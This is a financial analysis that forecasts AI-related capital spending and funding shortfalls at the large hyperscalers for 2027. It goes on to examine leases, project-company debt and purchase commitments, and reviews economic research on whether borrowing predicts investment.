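Alphabet accounts for much of the weakness in operating cash flow. S&P Global's Kataria (2026) reported in *Alphabet postQ* that the company's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter, three quarters ahead of the trend. Gerut (2026) reported in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that its capex hit a record in the third quarter while its cloud revenue doubled. Operating income rose by 30%, but operating cash flow fell by 13%.

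Most of the difference came from working capital. Rijo calculates that changes in assets and liabilities reduced cash by $17.4 billion in the quarter, after adding $3.8 billion a year earlier. Customers owed Alphabet more, and it paid more tax than it had recorded as an expense. Its inventory had grown from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion, probably because it now sells its TPU systems to other companies. Without the $17.4 billion outflow, Alphabet would have had about $8 billion of positive free cash flow, and the four companies' combined shortfall would have been about $9 billion.

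Part of this drain is likely to recur. The European Commission fine should not, but a growing TPU business needs growing stock, which Alphabet has to pay for before customers pay for the systems. This spending is also easy to misattribute, because chips that Alphabet builds for sale never appear in its own capex and should appear in the buyer's instead.

Meta's −$2.1 billion is less clear-cut because Meta (2026) subtracts principal repayments on finance leases when it calculates free cash flow, and Epoch's measure does not. If those repayments exceeded $2.1 billion, Meta's free cash flow was still slightly positive on Epoch's definition. Either way, it fell to about zero roughly a year before its trend line did. Meta has also agreed to pay up to $18.6 billion to settle claims by state attorneys general, and has so far charged $9.9 billion of that against its third-quarter profit. The payments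 will reduce operating cash flow in the quarters when Meta makes them.

Microsoft's free cash flow, by contrast, was some $10 billion higher than analysts expected, CNA reported, partly because late deliveries held down its capex. Had Microsoft matched the analysts' figure, the four companies would have been about $36 billion short. Epoch's date for the group held up partly because the delay at Microsoft offset some of the early deficits at Alphabet and Meta. The trend was accurate enough to predict that the hyperscalers as a group would need outside money by late 2026. Its dates for individual companies were much less accurate, but a forecaster needs them to predict who will borrow.

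### Why the twelve-month total was still positive

Over the year to September, the same four companies had free cash flow of $62 billion, according to Fitzgerald, even though it was negative in the latest quarter. Analysts like twelve-month totals because they smooth out seasonal swings, but the totals are slow to reflect recent changes because three of the four quarters are old.

The companies' twelve-month free cash flow was $151 billion at the end of June. Over the next three months it fell by $88 billion, because the third quarter of 2025, at about $62 billion, dropped out of the total and a quarter of −$26 billion replaced it. The total is still positive because the other three quarters contribute about $88 billion.

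The total also covers very different companies. Amazon's twelve-month figure fell from $1.2 billion in March, according to its first-quarter results (Amazon, 2026), to −$42.4 billion in September. Its operating cash flow grew by 29% to $168.3 billion over the twelve months to September, but its spending on property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion (Amazon, 2026). Microsoft and Meta's combined figure was still about $85 billion.

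Alphabet's operating cash flow exceeded its capex by $19.7 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, but the figure for calendar 2026 looks almost certain to be negative. In the first nine months of the year, Alphabet spent $4.8 billion more on capex than it earned in operating cash flow. The surplus therefore comes entirely from the last quarter of 2025, which drops out of the calculation when Alphabet next reports. Its 2026 guidance implies fourth-quarter capex of $63–73 billion. To break even for the year, it would need at least $68 billion of operating cash flow in that quarter, compared with about $52 billion a year earlier.

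Microsoft, by contrast, expects positive free cash flow for its full fiscal year ending June 2027, even with capex of $50 billion in the December quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 3% After-Hours As AI Demand Powers Q1 Cloud Revenue*.

### A forecast for 2027

The quickest forecast applies Epoch's growth rates to Goldman's 2026 figures. Capex grows 70%, from $750 billion to $1,275 billion, while operating cash flow grows 23%, from $778 billion to about $957 billion. The hyperscalers' operating cash flow would then fall about $318 billion short of their capex, before any dividends or other spending.

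The gap is a small difference between two very large numbers, so modest changes in growth change it a lot. The table starts from the same Goldman figures. Its cash-flow columns use the third quarter's 10% growth, Epoch's 23%, and the 30% a year that Brill cites as projected growth in hyperscalers' EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) from 2026 to 2029. EBITDA leaves out tax and working capital, so 30% is probably high for cash-flow growth.

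| Shortfall in 2027, $ billion | Cash flow +10% | Cash flow +23% | Cash flow +30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex +40% ($1,050bn) | 194 | 93 | 39 |
| Capex +55% ($1,163bn) | 307 | 206 | 151 |
| Capex +70% ($1,275bn) | 419 | 318 | 264 |

The shortfall ranges from $39 billion to $419 billion, although none of the growth rates is extreme. Capex varies much less, by about 10% above or below the middle row. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident about spending in 2027 and still have little idea how much the companies will need to raise.

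The companies' current rate of spending helps narrow the range for capex. Guidance for 2026 from the four largest spenders, less the $515 billion they had spent by September, leaves $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter. If they held that pace through 2027, they would spend about $860 billion that year. Growth of 6% a quarter would take them to $1 trillion, the figure that Fitzgerald thinks likely. Growth of 14% a quarter, equivalent to Epoch's 70% a year, would take them to about $1.2 trillion before adding Oracle. These estimates depend on guidance, which has risen sharply during 2026, although the top of the range fell by $5 billion in October. The companies have so far given no figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly".

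Banks and investors have published figures that can be set beside the trend:

| 2027 | Capex | Operating cash flow | Shortfall | Bond sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's trends from Goldman's base | $1,275bn | $957bn | $318bn | |
| Bank of America | up to $1,163bn | about $1,000bn (implied) | $163bn | |
| Invesco | | | about $200bn | |
| Goldman Sachs | about $1,140bn (implied) | | | $400bn |

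Goldman's estimate of 2027 capital spending follows from its forecast that debt issuance will equal around 35% of that spending. The estimate is within 2% of Bank of America's, and both are a little over 50% above Goldman's 2026 base.

The Bank of America figures warrant some caution because they come from LaC News24 (2026), an Italian news site, rather than from the bank's own research. The same article puts Meta's 2026 capex at about $150 billion, above the top of Meta's guidance, and says that big technology companies will borrow at interest rates of about 11%, much higher than the narrow credit spreads that Reuters and Invesco describe would imply. The phrase "up to" also suggests that the figures are the top of a range. They are plausible mainly because Goldman's forecast implies nearly the same capex.

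The trend differs from Bank of America's figures mostly on capex. Its capex is $112 billion higher and its operating cash flow $43 billion lower, which together account for the $155 billion gap between their shortfalls. Invesco's $200 billion falls between the two shortfalls and is very close to the middle cell of the earlier table. Brill expects free cash flow to reach its low point in 2027, then recover as capex growth slows and operating cash flow catches up, turning positive again by 2029. A constant-growth trend can't show this recovery because its shortfall widens every year.

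Capital spending will probably be lower than the trend implies. Growth of 70% on a $750 billion base would mean $525 billion of extra spending in one year, and late deliveries at Microsoft suggest that suppliers are already struggling to keep up. But Wall Street's forecasts may also be too low, since its estimates for 2026 started the year hundreds of billions of dollars below the mark. A central estimate of about $1,150 billion for the five companies, with a shortfall of around $200 billion, fits the evidence best. Capex could plausibly range from about $1,000 billion to the trend's $1,275 billion.

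### Why Goldman's bond forecast is so much larger than the shortfall

Goldman's $400 billion bond figure is twice Invesco's free cash flow shortfall, but the two are compatible. The bond figure is gross, so it doesn't subtract repayments of existing debt, and free cash flow subtracts capex but not dividends or buybacks. Similarly, for 2026 Goldman expected $250 billion of bonds despite a $28 billion free cash flow surplus.

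The identity converts the bond forecast into an estimate of capex. Operating cash flow of $957 billion plus $400 billion of bonds gives $1,357 billion. If the companies' other uses of cash, net of share sales and other borrowing, stay at the $278 billion implied for 2026, capex comes to about $1,080 billion. Alphabet's $33.7 billion of acquisitions, mostly Wiz, may not recur, and excluding them from other uses raises the estimate to a little over $1,110 billion.

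That is close to Goldman's own capex figure, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Goldman's analysts probably calculated the companies' bond needs from their capex forecast. Putting those bonds back into the identity then mostly recovers that forecast. Funding figures give independent information about capex only when they come from completed deals or a company's own plans.

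The trend's $318 billion shortfall is harder to reconcile with the $400 billion of bonds that Goldman expects. Covering it would leave only $82 billion for dividends, repayments, acquisitions and savings, net of share sales, compared with $278 billion in 2026. Unless the companies sold far more shares or drew down their savings, they would have to sell more bonds than Goldman expects or spend less than the trend implies.

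### Running the forecast company by company

A group total is a poor guide to which companies will raise money, because one company's surplus offsets another's shortfall. In the third quarter of 2026 the group shortfall was $26 billion, while the shortfalls at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta added up to almost $45 billion. If Microsoft stays in surplus through 2027, its spare cash will again reduce the group shortfall, and a $200 billion group shortfall could mean the other companies borrow considerably more than that.

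Amazon has the largest funding need. At its third-quarter rate, its shortfall would be $134 billion over a year, though that is an overestimate because so much of its cash comes in during the fourth quarter. Analysts polled by the data firm Fiscal.ai expect Alphabet's free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter ending in September 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). By that forecast, Alphabet fell into deficit earlier than Epoch's trend implied and will come out of it, which the trend rules out.

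In October, Oracle said its capex would peak in this fiscal year and the next, and pledged to raise no more than $20 billion of additional financing for AI through fiscal 2030. Because its capex already exceeds its operating cash flow, Oracle has few ways to keep spending at the peak under that limit. It can draw on savings or earn more cash. It can also lease equipment or have customers buy it, which would keep the equipment out of cash capex. A forecaster who believes the pledge should lower their estimate of Oracle's cash capex after 2027, even if the growth trend implies otherwise.

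Analysts differ most visibly on Microsoft. Goldman expects capex of $319 billion in its fiscal year to June 2028, against a consensus of $252 billion, according to Freedom Bunker. The $67 billion difference is nearly as large as Microsoft's annualized free cash flow from the September quarter, about $74 billion. If Goldman is right, Microsoft could move from a cash surplus to a shortfall before Epoch's date of late 2028 and start borrowing in the bond market, which it has so far avoided.

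Some of the largest planned spending falls outside all of these estimates. SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI and listed its shares in June, planned $88.1 billion of investment for 2026 and $278 billion for 2027, Finance.ua reported. Adding the 2027 plan to a $1,150 billion hyperscaler forecast would raise it by almost a quarter. But SpaceX has far less operating cash flow than the hyperscalers, so nearly all of the increase would have to come from new funding. Because the plan depends on money SpaceX has not yet raised, it deserves a much larger discount than Amazon's guidance.

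## Adding leases, project companies and purchase commitments

A forecast built from the hyperscalers' cash flows and bonds misses a good deal of construction. When a project company borrows to build a data centre and a hyperscaler agrees to rent it, the building appears in neither the hyperscaler's capex nor its bond sales. Hyperscalers also sign contracts for chips, power and buildings years before they pay for them. By late October 2026 the five companies had promised about $3.2 trillion in future rent and purchases, according to Bloomberg figures in Capital's Romanian article *Giganții tehnologici au angajat peste 3.000 de miliarde de dolari*. That is more than four times what Goldman Sachs expected them to spend on capex in 2026. Only a small part of this total belongs in a forecast of this year's building, because some of the payments run for 30 years and others cover equipment already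 counted in another company's capex.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) uses "shadow borrowing" to mean obligations that work much like debt but sit mostly outside a company's balance sheet. The usual example is a project company that repays its lenders with rent from a hyperscaler, which sometimes also provides a guarantee.

### Meta's Louisiana campus

Meta began building its Hyperion campus in Louisiana on its own. In October 2025 it moved the project into a joint venture with Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm. Blue Owl's funds own 80% and Meta owns 20%, and each side agreed to pay its share of about $27 billion in development costs, according to Meta (2025). That money pays for buildings, power, cooling and network connections, but not servers.

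Meta contributed land and half-finished buildings, and Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion of cash. The venture then paid Meta about $3 billion, leaving Blue Owl's funds with 80% and Meta with 20%. Meta's contribution must therefore have been worth about $4.75 billion, because subtracting the $3 billion leaves $1.75 billion, which is 20% of the $8.75 billion then in the venture. Meta valued its stake at $1.83 billion at the end of 2025, close to the $1.75 billion estimated here. So Meta had already paid for several billion dollars of the $27 billion campus through its own capex.

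The borrower is Beignet Investor, a separate holding company on Blue Owl's side. It sold $27.3 billion of bonds, mostly to the asset manager Pimco, according to TecnoAndroid's *Hyperion*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. According to Perera (2026), in *THE CLOCKS ON ONE BUILDING*, the borrower will repay the bonds gradually until 2049, and the rating agency S&P rated them A+, one notch below Meta.

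The bonds exceed the $21.6 billion that Blue Owl's funds owe for construction. The difference probably covers interest, which the borrower must pay for several years before it receives any rent. In July 2026, Meta set up a similar venture with the asset manager BlackRock for a campus in El Paso, Texas, that should start to open in 2028. The venture has $12.5 billion of debt, more than BlackRock's 80% share of the $14 billion cost, which is $11.2 billion (Meta, 2026). A forecaster should therefore count the development cost of such projects, not the size of the bond.

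Meta will rent the whole Louisiana campus from 2029. Each lease runs for four years, and Meta can extend it to a total of 20. Rent for the first four years is about $12.3 billion, less than half of what the bondholders lent, so the bondholders need protection in case Meta leaves. Meta therefore guaranteed the campus's value for the first 16 years, up to a threshold that starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. If Meta left when the threshold was $25 billion and the campus was worth only $15 billion, Meta could owe the $10 billion difference, provided certain other conditions were met. According to Perera, S&P thinks the guarantee would be enough to repay the remaining debt in most plausible cases of Meta leaving.

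The same campus appears in different accounts at different times:

| Period | Meta's accounts | Venture and its lenders |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | Early construction, as capex | Nothing |
| October 2025 to 2028 | 20% stake, as an investment; future rent, in the notes only | Construction spending and bonds |
| From 2029 | Rent, as a running cost; a lease liability and a matching asset on the balance sheet | Rent received and bonds repaid |

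Meta buys the servers separately, and they should appear in its capex when they arrive.

Fitzgerald wondered whether Meta's 20% share of the cost would show up in its capex. Meta's accounts for the first quarter of 2026 list the stake among its investments in private companies, so the payments probably count as investments rather than purchases of property. Adding the full $27 billion to Meta's capex would therefore double-count only what Meta spent before it handed the site over.

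Some critics think the venture belongs in Meta's accounts. Under American rules, a company must include a project company in its own accounts if it controls the decisions that most affect the project's finances and stands to gain or lose significantly from them. Meta says those decisions are finding new tenants and selling buildings, which it does not control. But the Wall Street Journal noted that Meta runs the construction, bears the risk of delays and extra costs, and has guaranteed the value of the campus. Whether Meta includes the venture matters a great deal to its creditors but does not change a forecast of total construction. If Meta had to include it, the venture's spending would move into Meta's capex and the forecaster would delete the separate entry.

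Meta puts its maximum possible loss on the venture at $45.99 billion. About $28 billion of that is the guarantee, $12.3 billion is rent, $2.4 billion is Meta's existing stake, and the remaining $3.3 billion or so is construction funding that Meta still has to provide. Only the construction funding is new money for building, and the $27 billion already includes it.

Announcements about the same site can also overlap. In July 2026, Meta raised its planned investment in Hyperion to more than $50 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+*). That figure might include the venture, Meta's servers, further buildings or all three. Until Meta gives a breakdown, adding $50 billion to $27 billion risks counting the same buildings twice.

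### How lenders paid for Anthropic's chips

Lenders to the Louisiana venture rely mainly on Meta, which has large, well-established profits. Anthropic, by contrast, had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how outside investors came to lend almost that much, with two of Anthropic's suppliers taking on part of the risk.

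The largest piece is $34.5 billion for more than 1 gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. A project company called AI XPV Platform borrows the money, buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the debt. Funds managed by Apollo led the lending, alongside Blackstone and several banks. They lent through three groups of notes, which investors call tranches:

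| Notes | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | US Treasury yield plus 1 percentage point | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Last | No |

Broadcom earns money from the TPU systems and promised to absorb part of the loss if Anthropic stopped paying. It could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Suppose investors were still owed $25 billion on the A1 and A2 notes and the racks sold for $15 billion. Those investors would receive the $15 billion, Broadcom would pay them the remaining $10 billion, and holders of the B notes would get nothing from the sale. Broadcom's payments are reportedly capped at $29 billion.

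The A2 notes pay 2.75 percentage points less than the B notes. A2 holders would accept a lower rate for their first claim on the racks even without Broadcom's backstop, so Epoch AI treats 2.75 points as the most the backstop could be worth to them. On $24 billion of notes, that is up to $660 million a year in interest once the project company has borrowed the full amount. The actual saving is probably a good deal smaller, but the published terms aren't enough to calculate it.

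The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive. Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24 billion of the $34.5 billion by the summer of 2027. If the stages were equal and began in July 2026, the lenders would release about $12 billion in 2026. Entering all $34.5 billion in 2026 would overstate that year's amount nearly threefold.

This spending is missing from the hyperscalers' capex because Alphabet records TPU systems it builds for sale as inventory, and the buyer is a private project company. A forecaster should add the chips as the lenders pay for them, but should check Anthropic's accounts first. The same racks might also appear there as assets, depending on how Anthropic records the lease.

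### Five sites for the same chips

Anthropic also needs buildings. It rents them from Fluidstack, a neocloud, which in turn rents them from project companies at five sites. Epoch AI lists the debt that each project raised and its power for computing equipment:

| Site | Developer | Power for computing, megawatts | Debt, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 | 3.200 |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 | 1.733 |
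| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 | 1.300 |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 | 3.250 |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 | 5.700 |
| Total | | 1,428 | 15.183 |

At each site, a developer provides the land, power connection and permits. Its project company borrows, builds the data centre and leases it to Fluidstack. Google supports the rent much as Broadcom supports the chip loan.

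Lake Mariner has the clearest published terms. TeraWulf promised to finish the buildings, and Fluidstack will pay rent for ten years from delivery, with two five-year extension options. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can either cover the missed rent and take over the lease or make a payment towards the project's debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

Google's support at Lake Mariner begins only when each lease begins, so lenders depend on TeraWulf until then. Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026) warns that if a building is delivered too late, the lease and any backstop attached to it may never take effect. This risk helps explain why the Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75%, more than the A2 notes, even with Google's support.

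The debt for the five sites is about $10.6 million per megawatt, within Cleary Gottlieb's range of $8 million to $14 million for a data centre without chips. So the building loans and the chip loan pay for different things, and adding them gives a fair estimate of the borrowing, $49.7 billion. Their capacity should not be added, because the 1.43 gigawatts of buildings will house the TPU systems and a forecast would count the same computing capacity twice. Anthropic's announced $50 billion should not be added to the $49.7 billion either, because the loans appear to pay for most of that plan.

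### What the notes to the accounts include

Most projects have no published loan terms, but listed companies have to disclose large commitments in the notes to their accounts. These include leases that have not yet started and purchase commitments, which are contracts to buy things such as chips, equipment or energy later. Companies leave both off the balance sheet until the landlord or supplier delivers. When a lease starts, the tenant records the present value of its rent as a liability, which is usually less than the total in the notes.

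In July 2026, the newspaper Nikkei put the five hyperscalers' "hidden debt" at $1.65 trillion in *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn* (Yamada, 2026). The total is accurate, but "hidden debt" is the wrong name for it. *No, Big Tech Isn’t Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt* (Leung, 2026) rebuilt it from company filings and found $821.4 billion of leases that had not started and $829.2 billion of commitments to buy or build things. Nikkei compared the total with $1.35 trillion of debt on the companies' balance sheets, but that figure includes every liability, such as unpaid bills and taxes. Their actual borrowings were about $430 billion.

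FactSet's figure of about $820 billion for lease commitments in the same month almost certainly covers the same leases as Leung's, so adding the two would count them twice. Fortune (2026) reported that the rating agency Moody's had counted $662 billion of such leases at the end of 2025. By late October the Bloomberg figure was about twice that, at $1.3 trillion. Purchase commitments had risen even faster, to $1.9 trillion.

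The total also leaves out some shadow borrowing. Nikkei put Meta's share at about $420 billion, which matches the sum of the $182.9 billion of leases and $237.7 billion of purchase contracts in Meta's accounts for March 2026. Nikkei's figure therefore excludes the $28 billion guarantee on the Louisiana campus and the $27.3 billion of bonds that finance the campus. At most, it includes Meta's rent there for the first four years.

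Sean (2026), in *Purchase Commitments, Explained*, collected the figures from three companies' filings for September 2026 and compared how they count:

| $ billion | Leases not yet started | Purchase commitments | What the purchase figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 130.5 | 924.4 | Open orders; the maximum amount where price or volume can vary |
| Meta | 355.7 | 454.5 | Contracts it cannot cancel; the minimum where terms vary |
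| Amazon | 164.9 | 254.4 | The minimum where terms vary; no ordinary orders that it can generally cancel |

Amazon's figure combines $159.6 billion for property and equipment with $94.8 billion for energy, digital content and software. Microsoft gave no total for purchase commitments in its accounts for the quarter, so the Bloomberg figure is based on Microsoft's annual report from June.

Alphabet's total is the largest, partly because its method of counting produces higher numbers. On its October call, the company reported $924 billion of purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and other obligations, which add up to the $1.08 trillion cited in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). The $924 billion includes multi-year agreements that reserve suppliers' production capacity through 2032, energy contracts that run as late as 2054, content licences, and components for the TPU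 systems that Alphabet sells.

Comparing commitments between companies is therefore of little use. Alphabet has $213.4 billion due within twelve months, more than its entire capex guidance for 2026. Amazon has only $63.9 billion of property and equipment commitments due in 2027, although it plans to spend meaningfully more than this year's $220 billion. These figures don't imply that Alphabet will spend three times as much as Amazon.

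Following one company over time is more informative, because its counting rules should stay roughly the same. Meta's purchase commitments due in 2027 rose from $47.7 billion in March 2026 to $121.4 billion by September. Some of that money will pay for rented cloud capacity and consumer hardware, but the increase suggests that Meta signed many of its contracts for 2027 in mid-2026, before giving any capex figure for 2027.

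### From rent to construction cost

The rent that companies disclose in the notes to their financial statements is a poor measure of construction costs. Meta's four-year leases in Louisiana add $12.3 billion to the notes for a campus that costs $27 billion to build. FactSet reports that Oracle has signed leases of 15 to 19 years, and total rent over such a long period can exceed the cost of the building.

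The rent on the Louisiana campus, about $3.1 billion a year or 11% of the construction cost, can be used to roughly convert future rent into construction spending. If other landlords charge similar rent relative to construction cost and the hyperscalers' leases last 15 to 20 years on average, $1.3 trillion of future rent implies about $570–760 billion of buildings. Spread over four years of construction, that would be about $140–190 billion a year, or about a fifth to a quarter of the hyperscalers' capex.

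The likely range is wider than those figures suggest, because the estimate rests on one deal with unusually short leases, and some leases cover energy equipment or buildings that are already complete. Even so, leased buildings are clearly large enough to matter in a forecast, though adding the $1.3 trillion directly would greatly overstate spending.

### What to add, hold or leave out

The aim here is the total cost of new AI data centres and chips in a given year, starting from the hyperscalers' capex:

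| Item | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Joint ventures in Louisiana and Texas | Add construction costs in the years when the venture spends them | After the handover, Meta's capex probably leaves them out |
| Meta's spending on those sites before the handover | Leave out | Meta's capex already includes it |
| The ventures' bonds and Meta's future rent | Leave out | They pay for the same buildings, plus interest |
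| Anthropic's TPU systems | Add what lenders pay out this year and hold the rest | A private project company buys them |
| The five Fluidstack sites | Add during construction, unless the developers' capex is in the forecast | A developer's accounts may include its project company |
| Broadcom's, Google's and Meta's guarantees | Leave out | They protect lenders and add no new building |
| Other leases not yet started | Convert to construction cost and spread over the years before the lease starts | The landlord builds first and collects rent later |
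| Leases in Microsoft's capex guidance | Leave out if already in the starting figure | Microsoft includes finance leases in capex |
| Orders for servers and chips | Hold for the delivery year and check against forecast capex | They become the buyer's capex on delivery |
| Rented cloud capacity | Leave out | The cloud provider's capex includes the chips |
| Energy, content and software | Leave out | They are mostly running costs, and the energy company pays for power plants |

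Double counting is easiest to miss with rented cloud capacity. According to *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the company was arranging a loan of about $4.5 billion in late November 2026, backed by chips and a contract with Meta. The same chips could appear in Meta's purchase commitments, CoreWeave's borrowing and CoreWeave's capex. Counting only the capex avoids this, because it is the only one of the three that measures the chips.

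Adding chipmakers to the list makes the problem worse. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of $1.7 trillion in purchase commitments by the five hyperscalers, Nvidia and Broadcom. The components Nvidia has ordered may go into chips that the hyperscalers have promised to buy, so the total probably counts some chips at two stages of production.

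Under these rules, the deals above add about $28 billion for 2026, less than 4% of Goldman's $750 billion capex forecast. The Louisiana campus adds about $7 billion if the remaining cost is spread evenly through the end of 2028. El Paso adds about $2 billion for the last five months of the year, the TPU systems add about $12 billion, and the Fluidstack sites add perhaps $7.6 billion if they take two years to build. The headline amounts are accurate, but adding them together would give $91 billion, about three times as much.

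### What companies can cancel or delay

The notes cover signed contracts rather than plans, but some contracts are much easier to leave than others. Meta's commitment under one multi-year purchase agreement is very firm, because Meta has moved $5 billion into a restricted account and can't use the money for anything else until it has met its obligations. Alphabet's energy contracts are also hard to leave, because they generally require minimum payments whether or not Alphabet uses the power, and charge substantial fees for leaving early.

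Open orders are less binding. Amazon leaves them out of its total because it can generally cancel them, while Alphabet's total includes about $122 billion that is mainly open orders. If Alphabet's suppliers offer similar terms, it could cancel a large part of that at little cost. Meta has also conditionally promised to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity over five years, an amount that shrinks if the provider finds other customers. Meta would then spend less, but the provider would still build the capacity, so a forecast of total construction should not change.

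When a tenant can end a lease matters as much as whether it can. Meta could leave parts of the Louisiana campus in 2033, after four years of rent, but the buildings would have been standing for years by then, so an exit would hurt the lenders or trigger Meta's guarantee without undoing any construction. A forecast is at greater risk if a tenant can end its lease because the building is late, since the developer might then struggle to borrow the money to finish.

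Similar risks apply to chips. CoreWeave's customers have to pay only once it delivers the capacity, according to Cape Fear Advisors, so a late site delays CoreWeave's income while it still owes its lenders. The lenders to Anthropic's project company limit their exposure by releasing money only as racks arrive. If Google delivered the TPU systems six months late, much of the borrowing would move from one year to the next, but the lenders' $34.5 billion commitment would stay the same.

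A hyperscaler that wanted to slow its spending would probably cancel open orders first, then let new leases lapse where construction delays allowed it. Chips on firm order would be harder to get out of, and energy contracts harder still. For the next year or so, delays are likely to reduce spending more often than cancellations, so a forecaster should usually move a late project to a later year rather than remove it.

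## Testing whether financing predicts spending

A correct count of deals and leases shows what companies have raised, but it doesn't establish that raising money predicts building. Economists have studied that link for decades, mostly among ordinary American companies. Their findings are a rough guide to the hyperscalers, which have been borrowing heavily for little more than a year.

### What companies do with the money they raise

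Share sales are poor predictors of capex. *Motivations for public equity offers* (Kim and Weisbach, 2008) estimated how companies used the money from 17,226 first-time share sales and 13,142 later ones in 38 countries between 1990 and 2003. In a 2005 version with a slightly smaller sample, companies selling shares for the first time put 7.3 cents of each extra dollar into capex within a year and 14.3 cents within four years. Research and development took 84.8 cents over four years. Companies that were already listed still held 62.1 cents of each extra dollar as cash after one year and 46.8 cents after four. Kim and Weisbach warn against taking the figures literally, because one estimate implies that companies saved more than a dollar for every dollar raised.

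One check on whether the money itself mattered used offerings in which insiders sell their own shares and the company receives nothing. Those sales had almost no relation to later investment, so the estimates probably don't just reflect the good times in which companies tend to sell shares.

DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Stulz (2010), in *Seasoned equity offerings, market timing, and the corporate lifecycle*, found that the typical company hoards little of the money it raises by selling shares. They studied 4,291 share sales by listed American companies between 1973 and 2001. After subtracting the extra cash a company normally needs as it grows, they found that the median seller had kept only 0.6 cents of each dollar raised by the following year. Without the sale, 62.6% of the companies would have run out of cash by then. But 40.3% would have done so even if they had held their capex flat, so only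 about a fifth of sellers needed the money because their capex had risen.

*Share issuance and cash savings* (McLean, 2011) found that American companies saved 23 cents of each dollar of shares they sold in the 1970s and 60 cents in the latest decade it covered. They save more when selling shares is cheap, to avoid having to sell when it is expensive. Hyperscalers that sold shares ahead of the AI labs' stock-market listings seem to have reasoned similarly.

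New debt is a better sign of near-term spending than new shares. In *Corporate cash shortfalls and financing decisions*, Huang and Ritter (2020) found that American companies from 1972 to 2013 still held 62.9 cents of each extra dollar raised from shares at the end of the year, but only 18.9 cents of each dollar of net new debt. Three quarters of the companies that took on net debt would otherwise have run out of cash that year, though Huang and Ritter note that some might have spent less if they hadn't raised the money. Companies saved more of their new debt in years when they sold public bonds than in years when they arranged a credit line, because a bond sale has fixed costs that make it worthwhile to raise a lot at once.

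At those averages, Alphabet would have added about $41 billion to its cash in the first half of 2026, when it raised $51.0 billion in net debt and $49.6 billion from selling shares. It actually added $25.2 billion. The comparison is loose, partly because the researchers measured cash at the end of the year. Alphabet's share sale was also far larger than those in the older data. The largest tenth of the share sales that DeAngelo and colleagues studied raised $415 million on average in 2001 dollars, and Alphabet's was more than fifty times that size even after adjusting for inflation.

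### Borrowing to fill a gap

Some economists think that companies have a fixed order of preference for funding. They use their own cash first, then borrow, and sell shares only as a last resort. This is the pecking order theory, and it implies that borrowing should match whatever a company's cash flow fails to cover:

> Deficit = dividends + capex + increase in working capital + debt falling due − operating cash flow

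*Testing Static Trade-off against Pecking Order Models of Capital Structure* (Shyam-Sunder and Myers, 1994 working paper, published 1999) tested the pecking order theory on 157 American companies from 1971 to 1989. The theory predicts that companies issue a dollar of debt for each extra dollar of deficit, but these companies issued 85 cents. The deficit alone explained 86% of the variation in how much debt they issued.

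The paper took capex as given and used it to predict borrowing, so it is weaker support for using bonds to forecast capex than it first appears. The result fits the view that hyperscalers borrow only to fill a gap that forecasters can already calculate. The sample also left out companies that had made major acquisitions, as Alphabet did in 2026 when it bought Wiz.

The pecking order theory has done badly in wider samples. *Testing the Pecking Order Theory of Capital Structure* (Frank and Goyal, 2000) examined a broad set of American companies from 1980 to 1998 and found that none of the theory's predictions held. Shyam-Sunder and Myers required 19 years of unbroken data, which favours large, stable companies with good credit. The hyperscalers are more like those companies, though under a strict pecking order Alphabet would not have sold shares while it could still borrow cheaply.

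### Plans and bond prices

Companies' own spending plans are the best predictor in this research. Lamont (2000), in *Investment Plans and Stock Returns*, used a US government survey that asked companies for their investment plans at the start of each year. The plans explained more than three quarters of the variation in yearly investment growth between 1948 and 1993. Lamont found that when companies departed from their plans during the year, the changes were correlated with their current profits and almost unrelated to stock returns.

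Plans can also mislead because managers expect recent trends to continue. *Expectations and Investment* (Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer, 2016) used a quarterly survey of American finance chiefs and found that their expectations of earnings growth explained both planned and actual investment. Past earnings predicted the errors in those expectations. Hyperscaler guidance could therefore be least accurate when the growth trend reverses, because managers would still be planning for the growth they had just seen.

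Bond prices can also help forecast investment. *The Bond Market's q* (Philippon, 2009) used corporate bond yields to estimate the ratio of companies' asset values to the cost of replacing those assets. In theory, companies should invest more when this ratio, known as Tobin's q, is high. The bond-based version explained 57% of the variation in US business investment from 1953 to 2007, while the usual version, based on share prices, explained 10%. The bond-based version also forecast investment growth one quarter ahead slightly better than recent economic growth did.

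In Philippon's tests, the gap between yields on medium-grade corporate bonds and government bonds explained about 1% of the level of investment but 48% of its change over a year. He cites Gilchrist and Zakrajšek, who found that a company's own borrowing rate helps forecast its investment. *Investment, Tobin's q, and Interest Rates* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2017) reported similar results for companies and for the economy as a whole. These studies all use the price of borrowing, and none shows that the amount a company borrows predicts its investment. A forecaster who has collected only deal sizes therefore lacks the more promising bond data, which is prices.

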